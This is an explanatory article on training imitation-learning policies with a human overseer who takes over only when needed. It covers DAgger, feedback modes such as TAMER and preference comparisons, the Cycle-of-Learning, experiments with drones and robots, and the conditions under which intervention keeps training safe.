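# Learning from interventions: training imitation policies safely with an expert who takes over only when needed

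## Imitation learning and the case for an overseer

Learning from interventions is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns from an expert's example and needs no numerical reward written by its designers. The machine attempts a task while a human expert watches and takes control only when an unsafe action seems about to happen. The expert's actions during these interventions become training data. Imitation is useful for tasks such as driving. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* that an explicit reward for good driving is hard to design, and that trial and error in the real world is highly unsafe.

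For a car that has to keep its lane, the *state* is the car's situation at one moment, given by its distance from the centre of the lane, its direction and its speed. An *action* is what the car does next, in this case turning the steering wheel. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does, and the *learner* is the machine whose policy is being trained.

The simplest way to get a policy is *behaviour cloning*. An expert drives while a computer records what the car observes and what the expert does. Each complete recorded run is called a *demonstration*. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the observation. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) traces the use of behaviour cloning for lane keeping back to the 1980s.

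### How a small steering error grows

Suppose the expert never strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, so every recording shows the road from near the centre. The cloned policy takes over and at some point steers slightly too far to the right. A second later the car is 30 centimetres off centre. No recording covers that view, so the policy extrapolates from the nearest examples. Most of those show the wheel held straight, so the car keeps drifting. At 60 centimetres the camera image resembles the training data even less, the extrapolation is worse, and soon a tyre is over the line. The data doesn't show how to steer back from there because the expert never drifted that far.

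This is *compounding error*. Small mistakes lead a policy into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, encountered it with a small drone flying through a forest. Their human pilots avoided trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned controller avoided trees less reliably and ended up heading straight for them, closer than any pilot had been. It then needed to turn hard, but the recordings contained no examples of hard turns.

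Supervised learning has guarantees for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. A spam filter roughly meets that condition because its decisions hardly affect the next day's mail, but a steering policy does not, since each turn of the wheel changes the next camera image.

### DAgger and the classical bounds

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the best-known remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first drives, and behaviour cloning produces an initial policy from that data. That policy then drives the car, mistakes included, and the expert labels every state the car visits with the correct action. The computer adds these labelled states to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it, and the process repeats. After several rounds, the engineer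 keeps the policy that does best on a validation test. In an optional variant, either the expert or the learner is chosen at random to control the car at each step, and the expert's probability of being chosen shrinks from round to round.

The same paper gives the two bounds that made the case for DAgger. Let a run last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for a step spent outside the lane. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured on states the expert visits. Then, by an earlier result of Ross and Bagnell,

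cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

The bound contains T squared because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with probability ε at each, and in the worst case that mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The bound is tight, meaning that some problems do produce quadratic growth.

For DAgger the bound is

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant.

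Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. ε is now the average loss of the best single policy on the states gathered over all the training rounds, including awkward states that an expert would never reach. The proof requires a strongly convex loss function and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. In its simplest form, it also assumes unlimited runs in each round.

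With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the behaviour cloning bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, equivalent to ten steps outside the lane in a run of a hundred. The DAgger term is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This figure is slightly too favourable to DAgger because it leaves out the constant, which could easily be larger than 0.1, and sets u = 1, which means a mistake adds only one step outside the lane. If the expert needs five steps to bring the car back, the term is 0.5. If a mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, u is 100 and the term is 10 again. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that it also depends on what the learner can achieve in the states it visits.

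Recent experiments support the basic idea. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a policy trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. Training on the same number of labels from states the learner had visited raised success to 87.8%. Using more than four times as many labels from the teacher's runs raised it only to 78.8%, so the source of the labels mattered more than their number.

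### What theory since 2024 has revised

For more than a decade researchers read the T² bound as a verdict on behaviour cloning itself. It is narrower than that. It applies when all one knows about a policy is how often it disagrees with the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Summed over a run, this loss measures how likely the policy makes the expert's entire run, so minimising it fits whole runs and not just isolated steps. With n demonstrations the learner's shortfall is then at most on the order of

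R × log(number of candidate policies) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. If reward accrues at every step, R equals T and growth is linear, which people had thought only interactive methods such as DAgger could achieve. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can do better.

Their result requires a deterministic expert, a set of candidate policies that contains the expert's, and a learner that uses one policy throughout the run. Quadratic growth remains if the learner has a separate policy for each time step, or if the expert acts partly at random and reward accrues at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) likewise cites T²/n as the tight rate in the tabular setting, where a policy is a lookup table.

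Later papers have looked for situations in which interaction still helps. One depends on how the expert's work is counted. Foster and colleagues counted labelled runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states, and on that count an interactive learner provably beats cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from and an interactive label takes less than about R/u times the effort of a recorded step. On several simulated walking tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. They add that a short stretch of correction by an intervening expert may take less effort than a separate query for each state in it, but they leave modelling that case to others.

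When the expert makes mistakes, learning from recordings alone can require far more data than querying the expert during training. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that a fraction η of the recorded actions is noise and ask the learner to match the expert without the noise. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in the run, T, by a factor of about (1 − η)^(−T). At 5% noise, that factor is roughly 170 for 100 steps and 28,000 for 200. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it visits itself, the requirement grows only polynomially.

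*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) bears most directly on the lane-keeping car, whose steering angle can take any value in a range. It shows that error can compound exponentially when actions are continuous, which is far worse than the old quadratic bound. This can happen even where disturbances die out on their own, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. Where the system is unstable, no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid it. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not help here because it requires the learner to match the expert's choices exactly with high probability, which is impossible with a continuous quantity. These are worst cases, though. When Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, longer runs did not make it worse.

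Compounding error can also be controlled without a live expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that in stable systems the policy only needs to commit to short sequences of actions at a time. In less stable systems, adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations is enough, because the recordings then include recoveries. For the car, this would mean jogging the wheel while a human drives. Compounding error by itself is therefore a weaker argument for interaction than it was in 2010. However, these methods don't provide anyone to stop a half-trained policy once it is driving.

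### Two practical faults of DAgger

DAgger does not provide that either, because in its plain form the learner keeps control while it errs and the expert's corrections are only recorded. When Ross and colleagues ran DAgger on their drone, the pilot moved a joystick to show the right action, but the joystick did not control the drone. Strictly, the algorithm required data from every situation the current policy got into, including crashes. The team instead let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing, and accepted that the data would then cover only the safer part of the policy's behavior. They argued that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can stay within that safe region.

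The other fault is that the labels can be inaccurate, because people steer by constantly adjusting to how the vehicle responds, and under DAgger it does not respond to them. Ross and colleagues found that their pilot could easily choose left or right but misjudged how sharply to turn, and often turned too hard. The vehicle's next move was also hard to predict, so the pilot's labels came late. The team drew a line on the screen to show where the joystick was pointing, and replayed the video at a third of its speed so that the pilot could label it afterwards. This helped, but the pilot was no longer labelling in real time.

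Kelly and colleagues argue that when control switches randomly between human and learner, the human perceives the switching as lag in the controls and starts to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when their corrections make an aircraft oscillate. In their simulated driving task, DAgger's learning became unstable in later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. They suspect that worsening labels were the cause, but did not test this separately. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) still lists this switching as a practical obstacle.

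In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) ran a small pilot study in which ten people each trained a robot to separate one object from a cluster. After 60 runs, policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and policies trained on DAgger-style labels succeeded 40% of the time. But in the paper's grid-world simulations, where a program gave the labels, DAgger-style training did at least as well as training on demonstrations, which suggests that human labelling caused much of the gap.

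### The intervention loop and its name

Learning from interventions gives the expert real control, but only some of the time. The learner drives the car while the expert, now an *overseer*, watches with hands near the wheel. When the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, the overseer takes the wheel, steers back to the centre and lets go. The computer adds the observations and the overseer's actions from this *intervention* to the earlier data and retrains the policy, and the learner drives on with the new version. The overseer feels the car respond, as in an ordinary demonstration, and the data still come from places where the learner's own mistakes have led. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, built this loop for a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform, with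 a joystick trigger for taking over. Training on a few demonstrations and then on interventions produced better landings than demonstrations alone for the same amount of human interaction, and used on average 32% less data.

The name "learning from interventions" developed over several papers. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human blocked catastrophic actions by a program learning Atari games and substituted safe ones. The program learned from rewards and penalties, so this was reinforcement learning rather than imitation. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) introduced "learning from human interventions" as a separate category alongside learning from demonstrations and from evaluations. In 2020, Bi and colleagues credited both papers with the framework and applied it to imitation, training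 a simulated car to stay in its lane. Other researchers, including Luo, Dong and colleagues in *RLIF* (2023), classify the same training loop as interactive imitation learning.

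## How engagement frequency separates demonstrations, interventions and evaluations

Bi and colleagues sort the ways an expert can train a machine by *engagement frequency*, meaning how often the expert has to act or respond during training. They rate it high for demonstrations, medium for interventions and low for evaluations. An *evaluation* is a judgement of the learner's behaviour, such as a score or a preference, that does not show what to do instead. They describe the scheme in only two sentences and set no thresholds, such as how many interventions an hour would count as medium. It is still a useful starting point, because each mode requires different skills from the expert and gives the learner different information.

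### Demonstrations

Because the expert performs the whole task, a demonstration gives the policy an example to copy for every moment of the run.

To give demonstrations, the expert must be able to do the task through the machine's controls, which can be much harder than doing it by hand. Most adults can fold a shirt, but few could do it by steering two robot arms. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) considers demonstrations the heaviest burden on the human, because the expert has to repeat the task until the recordings cover enough situations. One project that Goecks cites used about a hundred hours of human driving to train a car to steer from a front-facing camera.

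Demonstrations contain few recoveries, and they also don't establish the expert's purpose. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to identify that purpose by inferring a reward function from the recordings, but Waytowich and colleagues point out that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. A driver who stays in the middle of the lane may be trying to avoid the kerb or oncoming traffic, and the recording would look the same.

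### Interventions

In the intervention loop that Goecks and colleagues used, the computer stores only the frames in which the overseer is in control.

An overseer needs a demonstrator's skill, but must also recognise trouble early and rescue the car from positions a good driver would never have got into. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, warn that non-experts can't always do this. They describe a method by Chisari and colleagues that lets the teacher also judge the stretches left uncorrected, so that the computer can discard the bad ones. With this method, robots learned manipulation tasks from camera images in under an hour of real-world training.

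Interventions only cover mistakes that the learner makes while someone is watching. If a car never meets a cyclist during training, the overseer can't correct how it passes one. Interventions are also a poor way to begin, because the overseer has to take over constantly from a learner that can't yet steer. Waytowich and colleagues add that interventions alone do not scale to complex tasks that take millions of observations to learn, because the human has to supervise too much.

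### Evaluations: TAMER, COACH and preference comparisons

An evaluator never touches the controls and only needs to understand the goal of the task. Goecks gives the example of a robot arm with many joints in a tight space. A person may be unable to steer the arm through the space but can easily see whether it reached its goal.

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is one of the two methods that Bi and colleagues cite for evaluations. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced it in 2008. The trainer watches the learner and scores its actions, and as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) sets out, each score is −1, 0 or 1. From these scores the computer fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the score the trainer would give to action a in state s. The learner then chooses

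a = the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a).

Suppose the car is 40 centimetres right of centre. If the model predicts 0.8 for steering left and −0.6 for holding the wheel straight, the car steers left. Nobody has told the car that left is correct. It has to try steering left, or an action the model treats as similar, before the trainer can approve.

The original TAMER considers only the next score when choosing an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning that would be short-sighted, because braking now may only help ten seconds later. But a human trainer has usually thought about those ten seconds before giving the score, as *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains. The same paper treats the trainer's delay in responding as trivial. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes the delay more seriously, because it leaves the learner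 uncertain which step the trainer meant. The delay matters more when the machine acts more often. If the trainer takes half a second, a car that acts four times a second has made two more choices by then, while a machine that acts fifty times a second has made 25. TAMER therefore assigns each score to the earlier actions that probably prompted it.

A harder problem is that trainers change their standards. Early in training, a person may praise a car for wobbling down the road without leaving its lane, then give the same wobble a −1 a few days later. TAMER's model has to fit both scores for the same state and action, so its prediction ends up somewhere between them.

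COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, deals with this by reading the feedback differently. MacGlashan and colleagues, who published it in 2017, assume that a trainer judges an action against what the learner normally does. The mathematical name for this is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, and V is the total expected from that state if the learner follows its current policy. If the wobble has a Q of 6 and the beginner's V is 4, the advantage is 2, so the trainer is pleased. Once V has risen to 7, the same wobble has an advantage of −1. (Q changes with the policy too, but the point is the same.) COACH uses the feedback directly to adjust the policy, making an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism. Celemin and colleagues warn that an earlier method has the same acronym, short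 for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. In that method, the person nudges the learner's action instead of judging it.

In a preference comparison, the person watches two recorded stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues developed the best-known version in 2017. Their program fits a reward function to the answers, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise that reward. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the model assumes that

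probability of choosing A = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the total rewards are 3 for A and 2 for B, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. If people choose B more often than the predicted 27%, fitting lowers the rewards for what happens in A and raises those for what happens in B.

Comparing two clips demands the least of a person, but each answer provides only one bit. It doesn't identify which decision made one clip better, so the algorithm has to infer that from many comparisons. According to Celemin and colleagues, the policy in Christiano's method needs millions of steps to converge. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, conclude that preference learning mainly suits simulation because it requires so much exploration, some of it unsafe.

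An evaluator's mistakes are also hard to correct: Celemin and colleagues note that one mistaken punishment can take many further scores to undo, because it doesn't indicate what the learner should have done instead. A person who can only score the learner's behavior has no way to stop a crash.

### A 15-minute run in numbers

Bi and colleagues recorded their simulated car at 4 frames a second. In the six training set-ups they compared, the average intervention lasted 17 to 25 frames, so 22 frames (5.5 seconds) is a reasonable middle value. The rest of this example is invented.

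A 15-minute demonstration at four frames per second produces 15 × 60 × 4 = 3,600 labelled frames. If the learner drives instead and the overseer steps in 30 times, at 22 frames per intervention, the computer stores 30 × 22 = 660 frames. An evaluator who compares two five-second clips from the run every 30 seconds gives 30 one-bit answers over the same 15 minutes. A TAMER-style trainer who scores the run every three seconds gives 300 scores.

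To compare the amounts of information, suppose the computer rounds the steering angle to one of 32 positions, which takes five bits, and uses one more bit for the brake. Each frame's label then holds at most six bits.

| Mode | Time driving | Time watching | Separate acts | What the computer stores | Most it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 15 min | none | 1 | 3,600 labelled frames | 21,600 bits |
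| Interventions | 2 min 45 s | 12 min 15 s | 30 | 660 labelled frames | 3,960 bits |
| TAMER-style scores | none | 15 min | 300 | 300 good-or-bad scores | 300 bits |
| Preference comparisons | none | 5 min | 30 | 30 answers | 30 bits |

The counts of labelled frames overstate how much information they contain. Frames a quarter of a second apart look much alike, and on a straight road the right action hardly changes, so the 3,600 demonstration frames contain a lot of repetition. The 660 intervention frames are probably worth more each, because they come from places where the policy was failing. Even allowing for repetition, thirty interventions could hold over a hundred times as much information as thirty comparisons, in which the expert only judges.

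### What the frequency scale mixes together

"Frequency" here can mean how long the expert watches, how long the expert acts, or how much information each act contains. The table follows Bi and colleagues' order when frequency is measured by time at the controls. Measured by attention, the overseer and the demonstrator are equal, since both are occupied for the full 15 minutes. The TAMER trainer performs ten times as many acts as the overseer.

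That last result isn't just a product of the invented numbers. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* describes TAMER-style feedback as "not sparse", while Goecks and colleagues describe evaluation as shaping behaviour through "sparse interactions". Either can be true, since TAMER doesn't fix how often the trainer responds. Calling evaluation low-frequency is reasonable for occasional comparisons but wrong for a trainer who scores every few seconds.

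In practice, constant watching matters most, because an overseer who looks away can't intervene. The method's safety therefore depends on the 12 minutes in which the overseer appears to do nothing. Goecks and colleagues list the need for constant supervision as a limitation of their system. Watching a machine that rarely needs correction is also tiring. A company that took "medium" to mean that one overseer could watch several cars would lose much of the method's protection.

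Plain DAgger doesn't fit the scale well either. Once the learner has full control, the expert never drives, as in an evaluation, but still labels all 3,600 frames, as in a demonstration.

Bi and colleagues add to the confusion by using "Learning from Interventions" as the name for both the whole scale and the middle of it. Under demonstrations, the high-frequency end, they cite a 2017 paper by Zhang and Cho on query-efficient imitation learning, although that paper is about asking the expert less often. Celemin and colleagues put it among the variants of DAgger that try to reduce the expert's workload or improve safety. Under interventions, Bi and colleagues cite work on *kinesthetic teaching*, in which a person guides a robot's arm through a task by hand. Most people would call that a demonstration. Goecks and colleagues had cited the same work under interventions a year earlier, so Bi and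 colleagues may have repeated their mistake, if it is one.

The frequency also changes during training. The learner that needed 30 interventions in its first run may need only three in a later one. At 22 frames each, those take up 66 frames, or under 2% of the run. The later run is therefore close to an evaluation, even though the overseer has the same job and equipment as before.

A narrower definition avoids most of these problems. At each time step, let g be 1 if the human controls the machine and 0 if the learner does:

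executed action = g × human's action + (1 − g) × learner's action.

The *gate* is the rule or person that sets g. In a demonstration g is always 1, and in an evaluation it is always 0. In the example with 30 interventions, g is 1 for 660 of the 3,600 frames, or about 18% of the run. The frequency scale measures this share well, and the share shows how much driving the expert has to do and roughly how many action labels the learner will get. The scale is close to an older division by Waytowich and colleagues, who sorted the same three modes by who has control. The human has it in demonstrations, the machine has it in evaluations, and the two share it in interventions. Control is the better basis for thinking about safety, because a person can prevent a bad action only if they can override it.

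### Classifying by type of feedback

Surveys of the field mostly classify human feedback by the kind of information it gives rather than by its frequency. Celemin and colleagues separate feedback that judges the learner from feedback that shows it what to do, and divide each kind into absolute and relative. For a car drifting to the right, "that was bad" is an absolute judgement and "that was worse than last time" is a relative one. An absolute correction is a specific steering angle. A relative correction is "a bit further left", which the human may have to repeat several times before the learner steers far enough.

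Interventions and DAgger labels both count as absolute corrections in this scheme, even though only the intervening expert controls the car. The survey distinguishes them by the gate, and also separates human-gated methods, where the overseer decides when to take over, from machine-gated ones, where the machine decides when to ask for help. Ordinary demonstrations fall outside its definition of interactive learning because the expert finishes before training starts. Relative corrections have no obvious place on Bi and colleagues' scale because they give the learner a direction but not a complete action.

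Welte and Rayyes keep the distinction between corrective and evaluative feedback. They also compare the forms of feedback by information content, human effort, expertise required and scalability, separating much of what the frequency scale combines. They arrange the forms along what other researchers call the *exploration-control spectrum*. The less the feedback reveals about the right action, the more the learner must learn by trial. Demonstrations and corrections are near the control end and preferences near the exploration end. The order is much like Bi and colleagues', but the reason for it is more convincing. Training a real car by evaluation is dangerous because the learner must try bad actions to find out that they are bad, however often the trainer gives a score.

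In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions of feedback. One is called "engagement", but it refers to who starts the exchange, not how often the person engages. Feedback is *proactive* if the person volunteers it and *reactive* if the system asks for it. An overseer who grabs the wheel and a TAMER trainer who gives an unprompted score are both proactive, while someone who answers a preference question is reactive.

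This affects how a designer should read the data. The designer knows how the system chose the questions it asks, but people choose when to volunteer feedback, so those examples will be unevenly spread. For instance, overseers who are nervous about junctions will produce a lot of data about junctions. Metz and colleagues add that silence may mean agreement if someone could have given feedback. These differences don't depend on frequency, so ten volunteered corrections need different treatment from ten requested ones.

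The type of feedback is more informative than engagement frequency for choosing a training method. Frequency is useful for estimating how much human effort is needed, provided that the estimate counts watching and acting separately.

### The Cycle-of-Learning

If each mode is weak where another is strong, it makes sense to combine them. In 2018, Waytowich and colleagues proposed an order for combining them, called the Cycle-of-Learning, based on how people teach. A teacher first demonstrates something, then steps in when needed while the student practises, and offers criticism once the student is fairly competent.

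In their version, the human first provides several demonstrations, and the computer trains a policy on them by behaviour cloning. It also uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward the human was pursuing. The intervention loop follows, and after that the human only evaluates. In the final stage, the learner practises by itself through reinforcement learning, using the reward function learned from all the earlier stages. The process begins again for each new task.

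Waytowich and colleagues suggest switching modes when the policy reaches a set level of performance, or when the human time available for one mode runs out. They also suggest comparing advantages, so that the human hands over more control once the machine's actions look better than the human's own. Their paper was a proposal without experiments and left these criteria for later work.

Celemin and colleagues describe two studies that give some evidence for combining demonstrations with later evaluation, though neither included a human who could take over. They report that when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained programs to play Atari games, demonstrations and preference comparisons together worked better than either alone. In the other study, a robot experiment by Palan and colleagues, starting from demonstrations reduced the data that preference learning needed.

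### The drone-landing experiment

Goecks and colleagues tested the first two stages with their simulated drone. Its policy was a small neural network that received 15 numbers, including the drone's speed and the position of the landing pad in the camera image. It set four joystick commands about ten times a second. A landing counted as successful if the drone came down within half a metre of the platform's centre.

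Four people each trained the drone with demonstrations only, with interventions only, and with the combined method, in which the person demonstrated the first half of the landing attempts and intervened while the drone flew the second half. Training always started from a randomly initialised network. Each person repeated this with 4, 8, 12 and 20 attempts, and the team tested the resulting policies on 100 landings.

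With only four attempts, the three methods did about equally well. With eight, the combined method succeeded in 74.75% of landings and demonstrations alone in 54%. With 20, the success rates were 90.25% and 76.25%, and the combined method used 37.79% fewer recorded samples than demonstrations alone (about 1,575, which implies about 2,530 for demonstrations).

Training on interventions alone did worst at 8, 12 and 20 attempts. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to starting from a random policy. An untrained drone flies erratically, so people had to correct its flying before they could teach it to land. Demonstrations quickly taught it to fly stably but included few examples of recovering from trouble, which the interventions then supplied.

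The team also tried reinforcement learning with only a success-or-failure signal. After 1,000 attempts, the learner couldn't land the drone using all four controls. When the researchers fixed the descent speed and left it only two controls to learn, it reached 100% success after about 500 attempts. The signal came from the simulator, so this wasn't a test of human evaluation, but it gives an idea of how slowly a learner improves when it has to discover what to do from one bit of feedback per attempt.

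The comparison is fair in one important respect, because every method got the same number of landing attempts. People therefore had to pay attention to the same number of flights, even when they saved effort by flying less. The frequency scale doesn't show this difference between flying and watching.

Four people is a very small sample, though. The standard errors at 20 attempts were 5.63 and 2.72 percentage points, so the 14-point gap is a little over twice its combined standard error if the two results are treated as independent, which is only suggestive evidence. The experiment ran entirely in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and the program had a hand-built vision module to find the landing pad. Goecks and colleagues also tested only an even split between the two stages. They suspect that there is a best moment to switch and that it may differ from person to person, but they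 did not look for it.

### The same order in recent robot models

Interactive imitation learning now usually starts with demonstrations and moves on to corrections, according to Welte and Rayyes. One of their examples is DexCap, a 2024 system for two robot hands with 16 joints each. It first learned from people wearing motion-capture gloves, then from people who corrected it or took over while it worked. Training on the corrections improved its results on six household tasks by 33%.

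A much larger example comes from *DeMaVLA*, in which Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a model to fold laundry with two arms. It is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it first on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations covering many kinds of two-armed work, then on 37 hours of folding data that combined demonstrations with corrections. The corrections came from the same kind of intervention loop, with an operator who took over completely when the robot got into an unsafe or clearly bad state.

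In the test, the robot had to pull a crumpled item out of a basket, spread it on a table and fold it within five minutes. DeMaVLA succeeded in 92.5% of 80 trials. π0, an earlier model that the team had also trained on folding, succeeded in 76.3%. The difference was biggest on towels, where DeMaVLA succeeded in 100% of trials and π0 in 55%.

This doesn't show how much the interventions contributed, because the two models also differed in their design and earlier training, and Su and colleagues did not test DeMaVLA without the corrections. They did test the effect of the initial demonstrations. After the same shirt-folding training, the model folded shirts successfully 55% of the time with 500 hours of demonstrations, 70% with 2,500 hours and 100% with 5,000 hours. So the demonstrations clearly mattered a lot, which fits the drone result that interventions work badly on a learner that can't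 do anything yet.

Su and colleagues collected data for one type of clothing at a time, and each new type needed less. Shirts took 21.9 hours, then skirts 8.4, trousers 3.7 and towels 3.0. They attribute the drop to skills carrying over from earlier tasks, although towels may also be easier to fold than shirts. They expect interventions to become rarer as the policy improves, and suggest using the intervention rate to decide whether the robot needs more teaching.

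## The rule for intervening and when it keeps training safe

When a human sets the gate, control changes hands according to that person's judgement of danger. Bi and colleagues write this judgement as a threshold on a probability. Their version includes the overseer's reaction delay, which a later section covers. Without the delay, the rule is

executed action = π\*(s) if p(s, a) > 1 − δ, and π(s) otherwise.

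Here s is the present state, π is the learner's current policy, and a = π(s) is the action the learner is about to take. The overseer's policy is π\*, and p(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of the probability that taking a in s will lead to a catastrophe. The number δ, between 0 and 1, determines how readily the overseer steps in.

The designer has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In Bi and colleagues' driving simulator, the overseer intervened only when the car might crash or leave its lane. Running a red light or a stop sign was not a reason to take over.

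### Moving the threshold

Suppose the car drifts towards a parked van, and the overseer checks it every half second. The estimated probability of a crash rises from 5% to 30%, then 60%, then 95%. If δ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 and the overseer takes over at the last check. If δ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 and the overseer takes over one second earlier.

A large δ therefore describes a cautious overseer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) instead uses δ for the probability of failure that the designer will tolerate, so a small δ is strict in that paper.

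Lowering the threshold reduces misses, in which the overseer lets a real danger through, but increases false alarms, in which the overseer takes over from a learner that would have been fine. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake is. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 needless takeovers, the overseer should step in whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 1 in 1,000, which means a δ of about 0.999. How strict the rule is also affects what the learner picks up from interventions, as described in the next section.

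No threshold helps if the overseer's estimate of p is wrong. An overseer who hasn't seen the cyclist will put p near zero and leave the learner in control at almost any threshold.

### Why a watched learner can take risks

Demonstrations contain few recoveries, so a learner has to enter risky states before it can learn to recover from them, and without an overseer it would sometimes crash. Goecks and colleagues argue that an overseer lets the learner visit these states and learn to recover without being damaged. They add that automatic safety limits might offer similar protection but could keep the learner out of so many states that it ends up less capable.

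Training in a simulator also avoids real damage, but Saunders and colleagues point out that simulating people accurately is often infeasible, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. They compare the human overseer to the licensed driver who sits beside a learner.

### What the overseer needs

The argument only works if the overseer can see the danger in time. Suppose the car is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second and is 0.6 metres from a barrier. It will hit the barrier in 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 seconds, but the overseer has to act sooner because turning the wheel doesn't stop the drift at once. If steering back slows the drift by 1 metre per second every second, the car moves another 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 metres before the drift stops. The overseer therefore has to act within (0.6 − 0.125) / 0.5 = 0.95 seconds. If the car drifts twice as fast, it needs 0.5 metres to stop drifting,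 and the overseer has only 0.1 seconds to act, which is too short for anyone to do reliably.

Kelly and colleagues accept this limit and warn that their method is unsuitable wherever a human can't quickly identify and react to danger. Some dangers are also hard to notice, even for someone who reacts quickly. *HiL-ResRL* (2026), which trains robots for fine manipulation, relies on human supervisors to recognise subtle violations of force limits as well as obviously hazardous states.

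The overseer must also still be able to recover when they take over. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if changing course just before it happens can prevent it. Losing a point in the game Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. In driving, an overseer can steer away from a kerb at the last moment, but may be unable to recover a car that entered a bend too fast.

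The overseer has to pay attention constantly, because small lapses add up. An overseer who misses 2% of dangerous events has about an 87% chance of missing at least one in 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). To bring that chance below 10%, the overseer could miss no more than about one event in 1,000. This calculation treats misses as independent. A tired overseer's misses probably come in clusters, which makes a run without any misses more likely but leaves the average at two per hundred. A miss also doesn't always lead to a crash, since the learner may correct itself.

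Finally, the overseer needs to judge accurately what is unsafe. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled, which is annoying but not necessarily dangerous. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

### Blocking an action before it runs

Taken literally, the threshold rule applies to an action that the learner has not yet carried out. A system can implement this by holding each proposed action until the overseer has had a chance to block it. This prevents even the first bad action, but it only works where the environment can wait for a human, as a game can. A car on a road can't wait, so in most work on driving the overseer lets the learner act and takes over once something starts to go wrong.

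Saunders and colleagues tested blocking on three Atari games. At each step, the overseer saw the game and the learner's proposed action, and the learner received a penalty for every action the overseer replaced. William Saunders and Girish Sastry were the overseers, and the team slowed the games down so a person could keep up.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the team chose an event in each of three games to treat as one. All three were locally avoidable, meaning that changing course just beforehand was enough to prevent them, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game.

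| Game | Chosen catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player dies on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

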